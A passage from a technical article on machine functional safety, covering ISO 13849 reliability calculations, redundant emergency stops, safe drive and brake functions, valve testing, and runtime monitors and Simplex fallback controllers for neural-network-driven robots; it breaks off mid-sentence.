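Each performance level covers a range of average rates of dangerous failure. PL d covers 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, or at most about one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous operation, and PL e covers 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour. The designer finds the level from the category, the reliability of each channel, the share of its dangerous failures that the checks detect, and whether the channels have enough protection against failures with a common cause.

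For a contactor, reliability depends on wear. Manufacturers publish a value called B10D, the number of operations by which 10% of a sample have failed dangerously. Schneider Electric gives the conversion for one of its motor starters:

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year), and λD = 1 / MTTFD.

MTTFD is the mean time to a dangerous failure, and λD is the rate of dangerous failures. The starter has a B10D of 1,369,863, so at 10,000 operations a year its MTTFD would be about 1,370 years and its λD about 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. At one operation a year, the formula would give an MTTFD of more than 13 million years. That figure is meaningless for an emergency stop, because the formula includes wear from switching but not whatever makes a contactor stick while it stays closed.

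The contactors also usually fail dangerously more often than the electronics that switch them. DOLD's *SAFEMASTER LG 5929 Manuel D'utilisation* lists 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour for a Category 4 safety module. A single starter in the example above fails dangerously about 600 times as often, without counting redundancy or monitoring. A PL e rating for the module therefore doesn't mean the whole stop function is PL e.

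Diagnostic coverage (DC) enters through the earlier formula for the rate of dangerous undetected failures, λDU:

λDU = (1 − DC) × λD.

ISO 13849-1 divides coverage into four bands: none (below 60%), low (60% to below 90%), medium (90% to below 99%) and high (99% or more). It lists typical values for different checks, including 99% for direct monitoring, such as a feedback loop with mechanically linked contacts.

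The 99% credit for a contactor depends on how often it switches. The loop detects nearly every weld soon after it forms if the contactor opens every few minutes, but up to a year late if it opens only once a year. With yearly switching, it is safer to treat every dangerous failure as undetected until the annual test.

The average over a whole circuit can be misleading in another way. In the formula that Hauke and colleagues explain, unreliable parts weigh more:

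DCavg = (DC₁/MTTFD₁ + DC₂/MTTFD₂ + …) / (1/MTTFD₁ + 1/MTTFD₂ + …).

Suppose a sensor has an MTTFD of 100 years and no monitoring, and a contactor has an MTTFD of 20 years and 99% coverage. Their average coverage is about 83%, although nothing checks the sensor. If the two MTTFDs were swapped, the average would be about 17%. Hauke and colleagues point out that a circuit can meet the required average even if some parts have no diagnostics, and that designers then have to judge case by case whether this is consistent with the category. Anyone who wants to confirm a stop should therefore ask for the coverage of the final element itself.

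The check can also fail. In a single-channel system under IEC 61508, CNB/M allows diagnostics to be rated one level lower than the function they check, such as SIL 2 diagnostics for a SIL 3 function, as long as a failure of the diagnostics can't by itself disable the function. In a redundant circuit, Hauke and colleagues consider the risk very small, because the stop would be lost only if the monitoring and both channels all failed unnoticed.

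### What a second channel is worth

For a stop that people rarely use, the most useful number is the probability that it fails when someone needs it. Take a single element with a λDU of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and suppose that a technician tests it once a year (T = 8,760 hours), finds any hidden failure and repairs it at once. Just after a test, the probability that the element has failed is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to λT, or about 0.0088, at the end of the year. The average over the year is half of that:

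λT/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 230.

Now add a second, identical element, either of which can stop the machine. If the two fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is about (λt)², and the average over the year is

(λT)²/3 = (0.00876)² / 3 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 39,000.

Squaring the single-element average would give a figure that is slightly too low. The two elements go through the year together, so the chance that each has failed is highest at the same time, late in the interval.

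On these figures, the second element makes the stop about 170 times more dependable. But two identical contactors in one cabinet share a supply, a temperature, a maintenance schedule and possibly a manufacturing defect. IEC 61508 deals with this through a factor β, the share of one channel's dangerous failures that disable the other channel as well. If β is 5%, these shared failures behave like a single element with one-twentieth of the failure rate:

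βλT/2 = 0.05 × 4.4 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁴.

This is more than eight times the result for two independent elements, so shared failures now dominate the total of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. For stops that people rarely use, IEC 61508 assigns average probabilities of failure of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ to SIL 4 and 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ to SIL 3, so a β of 5% lowers this pair from SIL 4 to SIL 3 on that measure alone.

The same arithmetic shows which improvements are worth paying for. The table assumes that a shared cause disables every channel.

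| Arrangement | Average probability of failure | About one failed stop in |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 230 |
| Two independent channels, yearly test | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 39,000 |
| Two channels, β = 5%, yearly test | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,100 |
| Three channels, β = 5%, yearly test | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,600 |
| Two channels, β = 2%, yearly test | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8,900 |
| Two channels, β = 5%, monthly test | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 54,000 |

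Adding a third channel reduces the probability of failure by only about a tenth, while lowering β from 5% to 2% more than halves it. Making the channels more independent therefore helps more than adding another of the same kind. Monthly tests help most in this example, provided they also reveal the shared failures and don't cause new ones. Salem's two trip breakers failed together because of improper maintenance, and a technician who makes the same mistake on both contactors would cause the same kind of failure.

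The weak point of the calculation is β, which engineers can only estimate unless they do a detailed failure analysis, as Hauke and colleagues acknowledge. ISO 13849-1 replaces the estimate with a checklist of eight measures worth 100 points in total. Protection against contamination or electromagnetic interference earns 25 points, and diversity of technology or design earns 20. Physical separation and protection against overload earn 15 each, protection against environmental conditions 10, and well-tried components, failure analysis and training 5 each. Designers get all the points for a measure or none, and Categories 2, 3 and 4 require at least 65. The standard's simplified method treats a score of 65 as a β of 2%.

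Hauke and colleagues write that a β of 10% or more almost completely eliminates the benefit of redundancy. In the yearly example, two channels with a β of 10% would still be nearly ten times better than one, down from 170 times.

### An emergency stop with two different processors

For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, Wen and Tan (2026) built a prototype intended for autonomous vehicles in confined areas, with support from the Volvo Group. They tried to make its two channels fail for different reasons while keeping both on one chip. They also wanted a stop that doesn't rely on the vehicle's normal control algorithms.

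Channel A runs on a Cortex-R5, a processor built permanently into the chip. Channel B runs on a MicroBlaze, a processor that engineers build from the chip's configurable logic. The channels differ in processor design, memory layout, timing and program code. Each independently reads the emergency stop button and determines whether to stop. After a stop, someone must release the button and press a separate reset button. The channel then repeats its start-up checks before it runs again.

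Every 5 milliseconds, each channel sends the other a 32-bit message with four parts: a changing pattern, a sequence number, status flags and a checksum. These let the receiving channel detect a frozen or corrupted message. The receiving channel also compares the flags with its own state, and if the two disagree for 30 milliseconds, it enters an error state. Each channel keeps two copies of its critical variables and compares them every millisecond. It also checks its program memory against a stored signature and tests its processor. Each channel has a watchdog with a 50-millisecond limit. Channel A's watchdog is a separate hardware timer, but channel B's runs in software on the processor it supervises, so some faults could disable both that processor and its watchdog.

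Wen and Tan tested the cross-monitoring by disconnecting input wires and by injecting faults through a serial connection. Each channel detected all four kinds of disagreement with the other and entered the error state. The wire tests are fairly convincing evidence for the faults they represent. The injected faults are weaker evidence because most of the commands set a fault flag directly. Those tests confirm that the system reacts to a flagged fault, but not that its self-tests would find a real one.

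The coverage figures come from the standard's list of typical values, and the tests didn't measure them:

| Part | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 99% | 99% |
| Logic | 90% | 80% |
| Outputs | 99% | 99% |
| Average | 96% | 93% |

Both averages fall in the medium band, and Wen and Tan claim PL d with Category 3. Their averages are plain means, whereas the formula above weights each part by its failure rate. Wen and Tan give failure rates for the logic but not for the inputs and outputs. If the logic accounts for most of the dangerous failures, weighting would lower channel B's average towards 80%, which is in the low band. PL d might still be possible, because the standard also allows it for Category 3 with low coverage if the channels are reliable enough.

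The score for common-cause failures is less well supported. Wen and Tan give the design 80 points, including 25 for protection against electromagnetic interference that they assume for a future product and did not test on the prototype. Without those points the score is 55, below the minimum of 65. According to the thesis, cross-monitoring also can't detect a fault that affects both channels in the same way, such as a disturbance in a shared power supply. Using different processors helps against design errors but does little against a voltage dip that reaches the whole chip.

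The biggest gap is at the output. The prototype's channels drive indicator lamps, and no circuit combines their decisions into one stop signal or reads back what the outputs do. The 99% figure for the outputs is based entirely on comparing the two channels' decisions, which, according to the thesis, can't detect a failure in the output driver that follows.

Each channel has two output signals, one to request a stop and one to report its own health. The stop-request signal reads 0 in normal running and 1 after an emergency stop, while the health signal reads 1 in both cases. If the stop-request wire broke and read as 0, that channel would appear to be running normally, which is the weakness of energise-to-stop circuits described earlier. The other channel would still request a stop, but its request would take effect only if something downstream acted on a request from either channel.

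Wen and Tan acknowledge these limits, keep their claim at PL d because of the missing output stage, and list output readback as future work. The prototype can confirm that two different processors have each produced a stop decision, but not that a vehicle's drive has lost power. To confirm that, each channel could switch its own contactor, with the two contactors in series and a feedback loop from their linked contacts.

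## Checking that motion or flow has ceased, from the 2000s

Open contactors show that the supply no longer reaches the drive, but the arm may still be moving. Suppose its axis is travelling at 1.5 m/s when someone presses the stop button, that 50 milliseconds pass before braking starts, and that the motor then slows the axis at 5 m/s². Before it comes to rest, the axis covers

1.5 × 0.05 + 1.5² / (2 × 5) = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30 m

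and takes 0.05 + 1.5/5 = 0.35 s. If the contactors opened at once, the motor could not brake at all, and the axis would coast until friction or the holding brake stopped it.

IEC 61800-5-2, a motor-drive standard first published in 2007, defines safety functions that a manufacturer can build into the drive. Its three stop functions match the three stop categories, according to Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*. The table follows the account by IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, and adds the brake test, which IFA does not list among the standard's functions.

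| Function | What happens | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off (STO) | The motor can no longer produce torque | At most, the state of the shut-off path | Coasting and gravity do no harm |
| Safe stop 1, timed (SS1-t) | The drive brakes, and STO follows after a fixed delay | Elapsed time | The drive really brakes |
| Safe stop 1, monitored (SS1-r) | The drive brakes, and STO follows at low speed | Speed during braking | The encoder turns with the axis |
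| Safe stop 2 (SS2) | The drive brakes and then holds the axis under power | Time or speed, as in SS1 | As in SS1, and the power stays on |
| Safe operating stop (SOS) | The motor holds the axis in place | Position | The encoder turns with the axis, and something else catches the load if the drive fails |
| Safe brake control (SBC) | The drive orders the brake to close | The drive's own output to the brake | The brake closes and holds |
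| Brake test | The motor pushes against the closed brake | Movement under a known torque | The brake stays as good until the next test |

*Safe drive controls with frequency converters* (Apfeld, Zilligen and Köhler, 2014) points out that, apart from STO, these functions generally only monitor. An ordinary single-channel controller moves the motor, while separate logic compares the motion with a limit and intervenes if the motion passes it. Like the contactors' feedback loop, this logic works the same way if a neural network sets the targets. If the drive is broken, though, the monitor can't make it slow the motor, and can only remove the torque and close the mechanical brake.

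### Safe torque off

Transistors in the drive turn a three-phase motor by switching in a complex pattern that creates a rotating magnetic field. Safe Torque Off (STO) usually blocks the pulses that trigger these transistors. In one design, the pulses pass through optocouplers, components that transmit signals as light, and STO cuts the optocouplers' power supply. The motor then produces no torque, even if the drive's processor keeps generating pulses and the network keeps issuing targets.

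Schneider Electric describes safe torque off (STO) as a way to help prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor, so STO diagnostics check the shut-off path. In an example circuit from Apfeld and colleagues, a relay cuts the optocouplers' supply and a programmable controller reads back the relay's linked contacts. This reveals a stuck relay, but not a short circuit inside the drive that still feeds the optocouplers. The drive's manufacturer has to rule out that short circuit when designing the circuit board. The checks in SEW-Eurodrive's *Requirements for external safety controllers* detect short circuits in the wires that lead to the drive, and the drive goes into a fault state if its input signals disagree for more than 130 milliseconds.

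Many drives have a second shut-off path, an "enable" signal that the processor needs to generate pulses. If this path fails while the commanded speed is zero, nobody notices, because the motor is standing still anyway. Apfeld and colleagues describe a test for this fault in which the machine's controller blocks the enable signal, commands a speed well above zero and monitors the encoder. Any movement means that the path has failed. On the robot arm, a network that responds to a stop message by commanding zero speed would hide the same fault, so the safety logic should run the test with its own speed command, at a moment when unexpected movement would be harmless.

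Even when STO is working, two simultaneous faults in the power electronics can jerk the shaft by up to half a turn, depending on the motor's construction. On a milling machine where someone clamps the tool by hand, a much smaller jerk could injure their fingers. Direct-current motors carry a greater risk because they need no rotating field, so two failed components could keep one turning even with its pulses blocked. Apfeld and colleagues therefore require a further shut-off path in Categories 3 and 4.

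STO also leaves voltage on the motor's terminals. In the trade article *Safety II*, Tim Parmer of Siemens warns about electricians who learned on older machines, where the emergency stop opened a contactor. They touched the terminals afterwards without being hurt. With a safety-rated drive, they must also isolate and lock out the supply first.

### Braking with and without a check

SS1-t works like the timed category 1 stop described earlier. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions* describes a version in which the machine's controller lowers the commanded speed along a ramp and an external safety relay activates STO after a fixed delay.

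IFA warns that braking can fail unnoticed during the delay and that the motor could even accelerate. The arm takes 0.35 s to stop, so its timer might be set to 0.4 s. If the drive didn't brake, the axis would travel 0.6 m before the timer cut the torque and would still be moving at 1.5 m/s. If a fault accelerated it at 5 m/s² instead, it would travel about 0.9 m and reach 3.25 m/s.

SS1-r compares the measured speed with a limit that falls during the stop. For the arm, the limit could follow the planned ramp with a margin of 0.1 m/s. From t = 0.05 s, with t counted from the press of the button, it would be

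limit = 1.5 + 0.1 − 5 × (t − 0.05).

An axis that doesn't brake crosses this limit at 0.07 s, after about 0.105 m, and one that accelerates crosses it at 0.06 s. The monitor then activates STO and closes the brake. The brake still has to bring the axis to rest, but in the first case it starts doing so about half a metre sooner than with the timer. With a narrower margin, the monitor would detect the fault earlier but might also trip when the arm carries a heavier part than usual.

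IFA considers the monitored version essential for sugar centrifuges. If the load becomes unbalanced, a drum weighing several tons could break loose, and a defective drive might speed the drum up when it should be slowing down. The standard also allows a version in which the safety function itself controls the deceleration, but IFA knows of no product that does this.

A power failure can prevent a drive from braking its motor even when the drive has no fault. According to Apfeld and colleagues, the outcome depends on where the control electronics get their power. If they draw it from the drive's internal direct-current circuit, stored charge and energy recovered from the moving axis are often enough for a controlled stop. If they depend on the mains, the motor loses its torque at once, even in a drive with SS1, SS2 and SOS.

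### Stopping time and distance

Anyone deciding how far to place a light curtain from a robot needs to know the robot's stopping distance. Universal Robots' *Tabellen zu Sicherheitsfunktionen* describes how the company's robots continuously calculate how long they would take to stop from their current motion. If that time might exceed a set limit, the robot slows down. A safety function makes the same calculation and starts a category 0 stop if the stopping time will exceed the limit or already has. A second safety function limits stopping distance in the same way.

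For the arm, a distance limit of 0.20 m gives

0.05v + v²/10 = 0.20, so v ≈ 1.19 m/s.

The arm would have to slow down from 1.5 m/s, whatever speed the network requested. This prediction depends on the assumed deceleration. If a heavy part reduced the actual deceleration to 4 m/s², the arm would need about 0.235 m to stop from the permitted speed. It would therefore be sensible to log each real stop and compare it with the calculation.

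Universal Robots (2018) recommends these limits as the basis for the safety distance. For the emergency stop on an earlier series, Universal Robots (2018) gave a realistic maximum stopping time of about 300 milliseconds for the smallest model and 400 for the two larger ones, but a worst case of 1,250. A person walking at a steady pace covers about three times as much ground in 1,250 milliseconds as in 400, so the choice of figure makes a big difference to the safety distance.

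### Watching an axis that stands still

After SS2, the motor stays on and SOS begins. According to Schneider Electric's *SOS*, the standard controller holds the position and the safety logic checks it. Siemens' *Safe Operational Stop (SOS)* states that people may enter the protected area during this time without shutting down the machine. They may be working within reach of a live motor, so the safety logic has to detect any movement quickly.

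A standstill monitor can check speed or position. Lenze's *SOS with position monitoring* reports that one of the company's safety modules used to check speed, which did not conform to the standards, and that the new position check also detects slow drift. If the speed limit is 2 mm/s and a vertical axis sinks at 1 mm/s, the speed monitor does not trip, even though the load descends 6 cm every minute. A position monitor with a 2 mm window would detect the drift after two seconds.

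Kollmorgen's *SOS (Safe Operating Stop)* describes a drive that sets a window around the axis's position when monitoring starts, with an optional speed limit. An adjustable delay gives the axis time to stop before monitoring starts. If the axis then leaves the window, the drive activates STO. Each restart of the monitoring sets a new reference point, so drift could add up over many short stops. The operator should therefore also compare the position with a fixed reference.

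Vibration can cause false alarms when the limits are narrow. If a nearby press shakes the axis by 0.1 mm to either side 20 times a second, the axis reaches a peak speed of 2π × 20 × 0.1 ≈ 12.6 mm/s. That is six times the speed limit in the example, although the axis stays well inside the position window. Averaging the speed over a full cycle of the vibration would prevent this false alarm but delay a real one by up to about 50 milliseconds. The drive-manual entry *p9530 SI Motion standstill tolerance (Control Unit)* advises setting the safety window slightly wider than the limit of the ordinary standstill monitoring, because the ordinary monitoring might otherwise be ineffective. Each false alarm also removes the torque that is holding the load.

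The axis can also travel beyond the window before it stops. Apfeld and colleagues point out that designers have to set any position limit lower than the permitted range, because the monitor needs time to detect a violation and the axis needs time to stop. Suppose a fault accelerates the arm's axis downwards at 5 m/s². The axis leaves a 2 mm window after 28 milliseconds. If the monitor needs another 10 milliseconds to remove the torque and the brake then takes 100 milliseconds to engage, the load will have dropped about 7 cm by then, 36 times the width that the engineer entered.

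These checks depend on the encoder. Pilz (2012) notes that the sensors in drives are generally not safety-related and need monitoring themselves. Many encoders output two signals, the sine and cosine of the shaft's angle, whose squares add up to 1. Electrical faults change this sum, so the drive can detect them. But if the encoder's shaft comes loose from the motor's, both signals stay valid and the drive can't detect the fault without additional measures, according to IFA's *Do safe drive controls also require safe position encoders?* (2013).

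One remedy is to make the coupling so strong that designers can rule out its failure. IFA requires this for a single encoder at performance level d. IFA also mentions comparing the measured movement with the movement the motor's drive signal should produce, but not for vertical axes, where gravity also moves the load.

A second encoder helps if it can't fail in the same way as the first. In *Safety II*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the safety manufacturer Pilz asks what happens if both encoders slip together, so that "neither of them are right but they still agree". On the arm, an encoder on the motor and another on the load would disagree if the coupling between motor and load broke. The drive manual *Overview* describes such a pair, with one encoder built into the motor and one added by the machine builder. During a long standstill, the axis must also make a small oscillation about once an hour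 to keep the monitoring valid. An error between two oscillations remains undetected, so someone could be working under a load for up to about an hour before the error is found.

### The brake and the 5 cm drop

A vertical axis falls if its torque disappears before the brake has closed. If the brake takes 100 milliseconds to engage and friction is negligible, the load drops

½ × 9.81 × 0.1² ≈ 0.049 m, or about 5 cm.

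By then the load is falling at almost 1 m/s, and if the brake slows it at 5 m/s², it falls nearly 10 cm further. Starting STO and SBC at the same moment, which IFA gives as an example of SBC in use, therefore still lets the load drop. A planned stop avoids the drop if the motor holds the axis until the brake has closed, as on the Universal Robots arms described earlier. If the drive has failed, the motor may not be able to hold the axis, so people's hands have to be far enough below the load to allow for the drop.

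SBC does not prove that the brake has closed, so drives also test the brake. The static test described earlier uses 1.3 times the load torque, whereas Apfeld and colleagues recommend 1.5 times the maximum. They also recommend a dynamic test at least once a year. The control system switches off the motor's torque shortly before the brake engages, at a defined speed and load, and then measures how far and how long the axis continues to move. If either value is too high, the machine must not run again. This test covers both parts of the drop calculated above, the fall before the brake engages and the distance the brake then needs to stop the axis.

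A static brake test takes less effort, and a machine can run it when the result matters most. SEW-Eurodrive's *Regular call-up of the brake test* allows the test immediately before someone enters, if a locked guard safely prevents access until the brake has passed. In Lenze's *i950 with Extended Safety*, an emergency stop starts a monitored SS1 and closes the brake after a delay. The drive then tests the brake automatically when STO ends.

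DGUV does not apply the rule of thumb of 100 tests for every use of a safety function to vertical axes. It considers that many tests unnecessary, citing the accident history, and accepts that designers then can't use the simplified method to calculate a performance level. If only hands and arms can get under the axis, and only briefly, DGUV accepts one regularly tested brake. If people have to stand under it to load or assemble parts, DGUV asks for redundant protection, such as a second brake. When the machine enters service, someone also has to simulate a failed brake and check that the machine reacts correctly.

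### Valves, and the flow behind them

A chemical plant has the same problem with its shutdown valves. When the safety system cuts the air or current that holds such a valve open, a spring usually closes it. Other equipment may act on signals from the valve's limit switches. Integrated Publishing, for example, describes interlocks that stop a pump automatically when one of its isolation valves closes. The monitor has to allow for the valve's normal travel time, because an alarm after two seconds isn't useful if the valve takes 10 seconds to close.

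A shutdown valve may stay open for years, and closing it fully to test it would stop production. Many plants therefore use a partial-stroke test, which closes the valve partway, often by 10% to 20%, and reopens it while the process runs. A position sensor records how far and how fast the valve moved. The test detects a valve that has stuck open, and a slow response may indicate growing friction or a weak actuator.

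But the valve never reaches its seat in this test, so the test can miss debris blocking the last part of its travel, a spring too weak to close it against the full pressure, or a worn seat that leaks. Some test devices also release the actuator's air through a different path from the one used in an emergency. The test then does not exercise the solenoid valve on the emergency path, much as a manual trip at Salem did not exercise the undervoltage attachment.

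Failures that partial strokes cannot reveal limit the benefit of testing more often. If the valve's dangerous failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour and partial strokes can reveal 60% of these failures (both figures are invented), the λT/2 formula from the previous section gives an average probability of failure of about 1 in 230 with only a full test each year. Adding monthly partial strokes lowers this to about 1 in 510. Daily ones would lower it only to about 1 in 570, because the other 40% of failures can be found only by the annual full test.

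Flow and pressure readings are a second kind of evidence, and they bear directly on the hazard if the danger comes from what flows through the pipe. They still need interpretation, because flow can stop for several reasons.

| Position signal | Flow reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | None | The valve has closed, or something else has also stopped the flow |
| Closed | Some | The valve leaks, its stem has broken, or the signal is wrong |
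| Not closed | None | A pump has stopped or another valve has closed, so flow may resume |
| Not closed | Some | The stop has failed |

Flow meters are often poor at detecting small leaks, and many display zero below a preset threshold. A pressure gauge can be more sensitive if operators trap gas in a section of pipe beyond the closed valve. If the section holds 0.5 m³ and its pressure rises by 0.1 bar in 10 minutes at constant temperature, about 50 litres of gas, measured at atmospheric pressure, have leaked in, or 5 litres a minute. Operators also have to measure the temperature, because the pressure of gas trapped at 10 bar and 20°C would rise by the same amount if the gas warmed by 3°C.

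## Separate monitors for software and neural-network controllers, to 2026

Brake tests and standstill monitors check the equipment that carries out a stop. A faulty controller can't be trusted to order a stop, so designers also add a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that watches the running system and intervenes when the system violates a stated condition.

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine had little protection of this kind. It gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993). On earlier models, software mainly made the machine more convenient to operate by hand. For the Therac-25, the designers removed many of the hardware interlocks and moved safety checks into software (Computing Cases, *System Safety*). Nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, so information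 about how the manufacturer developed the software is incomplete (Leveson, *Medical Devices*).

One of the later corrections was a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The circuit can't prevent the first unsafe pulse, but it can halt the beam without relying on the software.

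### A second processor for the throttle

Engineers call the general arrangement a monitor-actuator pair. The "actuator" here is the processor that calculates the commands, not a motor or valve. The monitor is a second processor on separate hardware, so that a crash of the first can't disable both. It reads its own sensor inputs and can cut the output regardless of what the first processor does. A monitor that only sends a reset request to the first processor's software doesn't meet this last condition, because faulty software may not respond. The aviation software standard DO-178B similarly requires that the failure that causes the hazard not also disable the monitor.

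Electronic throttle control is a good example. The throttle is a plate that controls how much air enters a petrol engine. In older cars, a cable connects it to the accelerator pedal. In newer ones, sensors measure the pedal's position, a processor calculates how far to open the plate, and an electric motor turns it against springs. If the motor loses current, the springs return the plate to a nearly closed position and the engine runs at or slightly above idle. The unpowered state is therefore the safe one, which is not true of the vertical arm with a failed brake.

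A typical monitored throttle works as follows:

1. The main processor and the monitor each read the pedal. In Delphi's system for the 2000 model year, for example, a second processor read the sensors and switches again.
2. The main processor calculates the opening and drives the motor.
3. The monitor calculates the largest opening that the pedal, the brake pedal and functions such as cruise control could justify.
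4. It compares this limit with the measured position of the plate.
5. If the plate stays open too far for too long, the monitor switches off the motor's power electronics through its own wire.

The monitor only needs an upper limit, so its program can be much simpler than the one it checks.

The monitor also has to check that the main processor still works properly. A plain watchdog can't do this reliably, as explained earlier, so the monitor uses a challenge-and-response watchdog. It sends a number that changes each time, and the main processor has to use it in test calculations that exercise its arithmetic, memory and the steps of the throttle program. Only one answer is correct, and it has to arrive within a set time window. With 16 possible answers, a program that answers at random has a 1 in 16 chance of passing once, but only about a 1 in 4,100 chance of passing three times in a row.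 After several wrong or late answers, the monitor cuts the motor's power. The main processor can also test the monitor by deliberately sending a wrong answer and checking that the monitor's error count rises.

None of this works if the monitor's shut-off path has failed, so the system tests the path before the engine starts. The monitor switches off the power electronics, the main processor commands the plate to open, and the position sensor has to show that the plate stays where the springs hold it. If the plate moves, the shut-off path has failed and the system should not allow normal driving.

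| Fault | What reveals it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The main program freezes | A missing answer | Within a few questions |
| The program keeps sending one old answer | A wrong answer to a new question | Within a few questions |
| The calculated opening is too large | Comparison with the monitor's limit | While driving |
| The monitor can't switch off the motor | Movement during the start-up test | At the next start |
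| A return spring has broken | The plate's resting position | At the next start |

The start-up test greatly reduces the probability that the shut-off fails when needed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shut-off path fails once in a million operating hours and the car runs for 400 hours a year. With a yearly test, the λT/2 formula gives an average probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000. With a test before every one-hour trip, it gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 2 million, provided that the test reveals every fault in the path. Like the feedback loop on a pair of contactors, this test provides evidence about the switch itself. Newer designs for neural networks usually have no equivalent.

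### The Simplex architecture

Cutting the power is not enough for a machine that needs control to reach a safe state. The Simplex architecture adds a fallback controller, a simpler and trusted controller that takes over from the complex one. Engineers originally proposed it as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. With a neural network as the high-performance controller, it works like this:

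1. The network reads the sensors and issues a command.
2. The runtime monitor measures the state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
3. The monitor checks whether this state lies in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can still bring the machine to safety.
4. If it does, the network's command goes to the motors.
5. If the state is about to leave the region, a switch disconnects the network and connects the fallback controller.
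6. The fallback controller brings the machine to a safe state. Depending on the design, the network then regains control, or the switch stays latched.

For the robot arm, the fallback could be the fixed braking ramp, and the stopping distance calculated earlier gives the recoverable region. At speed v, the distance to the end of the arm's travel must be greater than

0.05v + v²/10.

At 1.4 m/s the arm needs 0.266 m to stop. If the monitor checks only every 10 milliseconds, it also has to allow for how much the network could accelerate the arm before the next check. At 5 m/s², the arm would reach 1.45 m/s and cover another 0.014 m in that time, and it would then need 0.283 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch when about 0.30 m remains.

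This calculation uses the arm's measured motion, its braking performance and the greatest acceleration that the motor can produce, and it assumes that the network will issue the worst possible command. It does not depend on the network's parameters, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without recalculating the region. The architecture is attractive for opaque controllers because nobody has to verify the network itself. The difficulty lies instead in verifying the machine and its fallback. For a walking robot, it is difficult even to predict whether a stop is still possible.

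The calculation assumes the switch works. If the switch sticks, the arm will hit the end of its travel even if the monitor identifies the right moment to within a millimetre.

### A pendulum and a rover on one chip

Nesti and colleagues built two versions of Simplex for controllers based on deep learning. Each version runs on a single chip. A hypervisor, a layer of software, splits the chip into an untrusted side and a safe side, each with its own processors and memory. The network runs on the untrusted side, while the monitor and the fallback controller run on the safe side. The network's commands can reach the motors only through the safe side.

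The first test machine was a Furuta pendulum. A motor turns a horizontal arm, and a pole swings freely at its end. The controller must keep the pole upright by moving the arm. The untrusted side ran Linux on three virtual processors with 2 GB of memory, while the safe side needed only one virtual processor, 256 MB and a small real-time operating system.

The machine's state x consists of two angles and two angular velocities. Nobody can calculate the recoverable region exactly, so the researchers fitted an ellipsoid inside it. The state is inside the ellipsoid if

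xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The value of xᵀPx is therefore an index of how close the pendulum is to the edge. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it drops below 0.1. This gap prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

The researchers trained the small, 769-parameter network in simulation. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pendulum back to balance, and the network then resumed control. The published recording shows only one such push, so it demonstrates the mechanism but gives no failure rate.

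The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and took at most 0.4 microseconds to calculate the index. In 10,000 samples, a full exchange with the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, against a control period of 4 milliseconds. The slowest exchange left only 24 microseconds to spare, and 10,000 samples cover just 40 seconds at one sample per period, so longer delays are quite possible. The design handles them sensibly, because the monitor also checks whether fresh commands are arriving from the network and can switch if they are not.

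The ellipsoid is less certain. A bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region between two checks, so a strict guarantee needs a prediction one step ahead, as in the arm example. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction to save computing time. They argued that the ellipsoid was a conservative estimate of that region and reported that the problem had never occurred in their experiments. They also varied the parameters of the pendulum model by 5% and found that the fallback worked from every boundary point they sampled, but acknowledged that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

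The safe state in the pendulum test was a balanced pole, not a stop, and the encoders measured the return to balance. The second machine, a small four-wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s, had to stop. Its safe side measured distances ten times a second with a lidar (a laser scanner). As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe side limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally commanded a stop. A person then had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

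The researchers drove the rover towards a wall at close to full speed and, during a normal run, threw a cardboard box in front of it. The box triggered a stop command within one lidar period of 100 milliseconds, during which a rover at full speed would cover 30 cm. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The safe side limited the speed where necessary, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

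In the wall test, the researchers recorded the rover's measured speed as it braked, but the monitor they describe doesn't use that speed to confirm a stop. It would be simple to add a check that the rover has come to rest within, say, one second and to cut the motor power through a separate contactor if it hasn't. Wheel speed alone would be a poor signal for this check, because locked wheels can read zero while the rover slides. The wheels slipped on the smooth corridor floor, so the researchers had to set the speed limits by experiment. The lidar distance to the wall would be better evidence that the rover has stopped.

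Using one chip saves space, weight and power, which matters on a small robot. But one supply fault can then disable the network, the monitor and the fallback together. Wen and Tan's two-processor emergency stop has the same weakness. The rover's safe side runs Linux too, though a reduced version without internet access.

### Latched fallback on a six-tonne robot

Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, applied a similar idea to a 6,000 kg wheeled robot. On each side, an electric motor drives a hydraulic pump, which powers the wheels. A neural network for each side converts the desired wheel speed into a motor speed. They trained the networks on a million pairs of motor and wheel speeds.

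The monitor compares the measured wheel speed with the desired one. Its limit on the error, t seconds after the start, is

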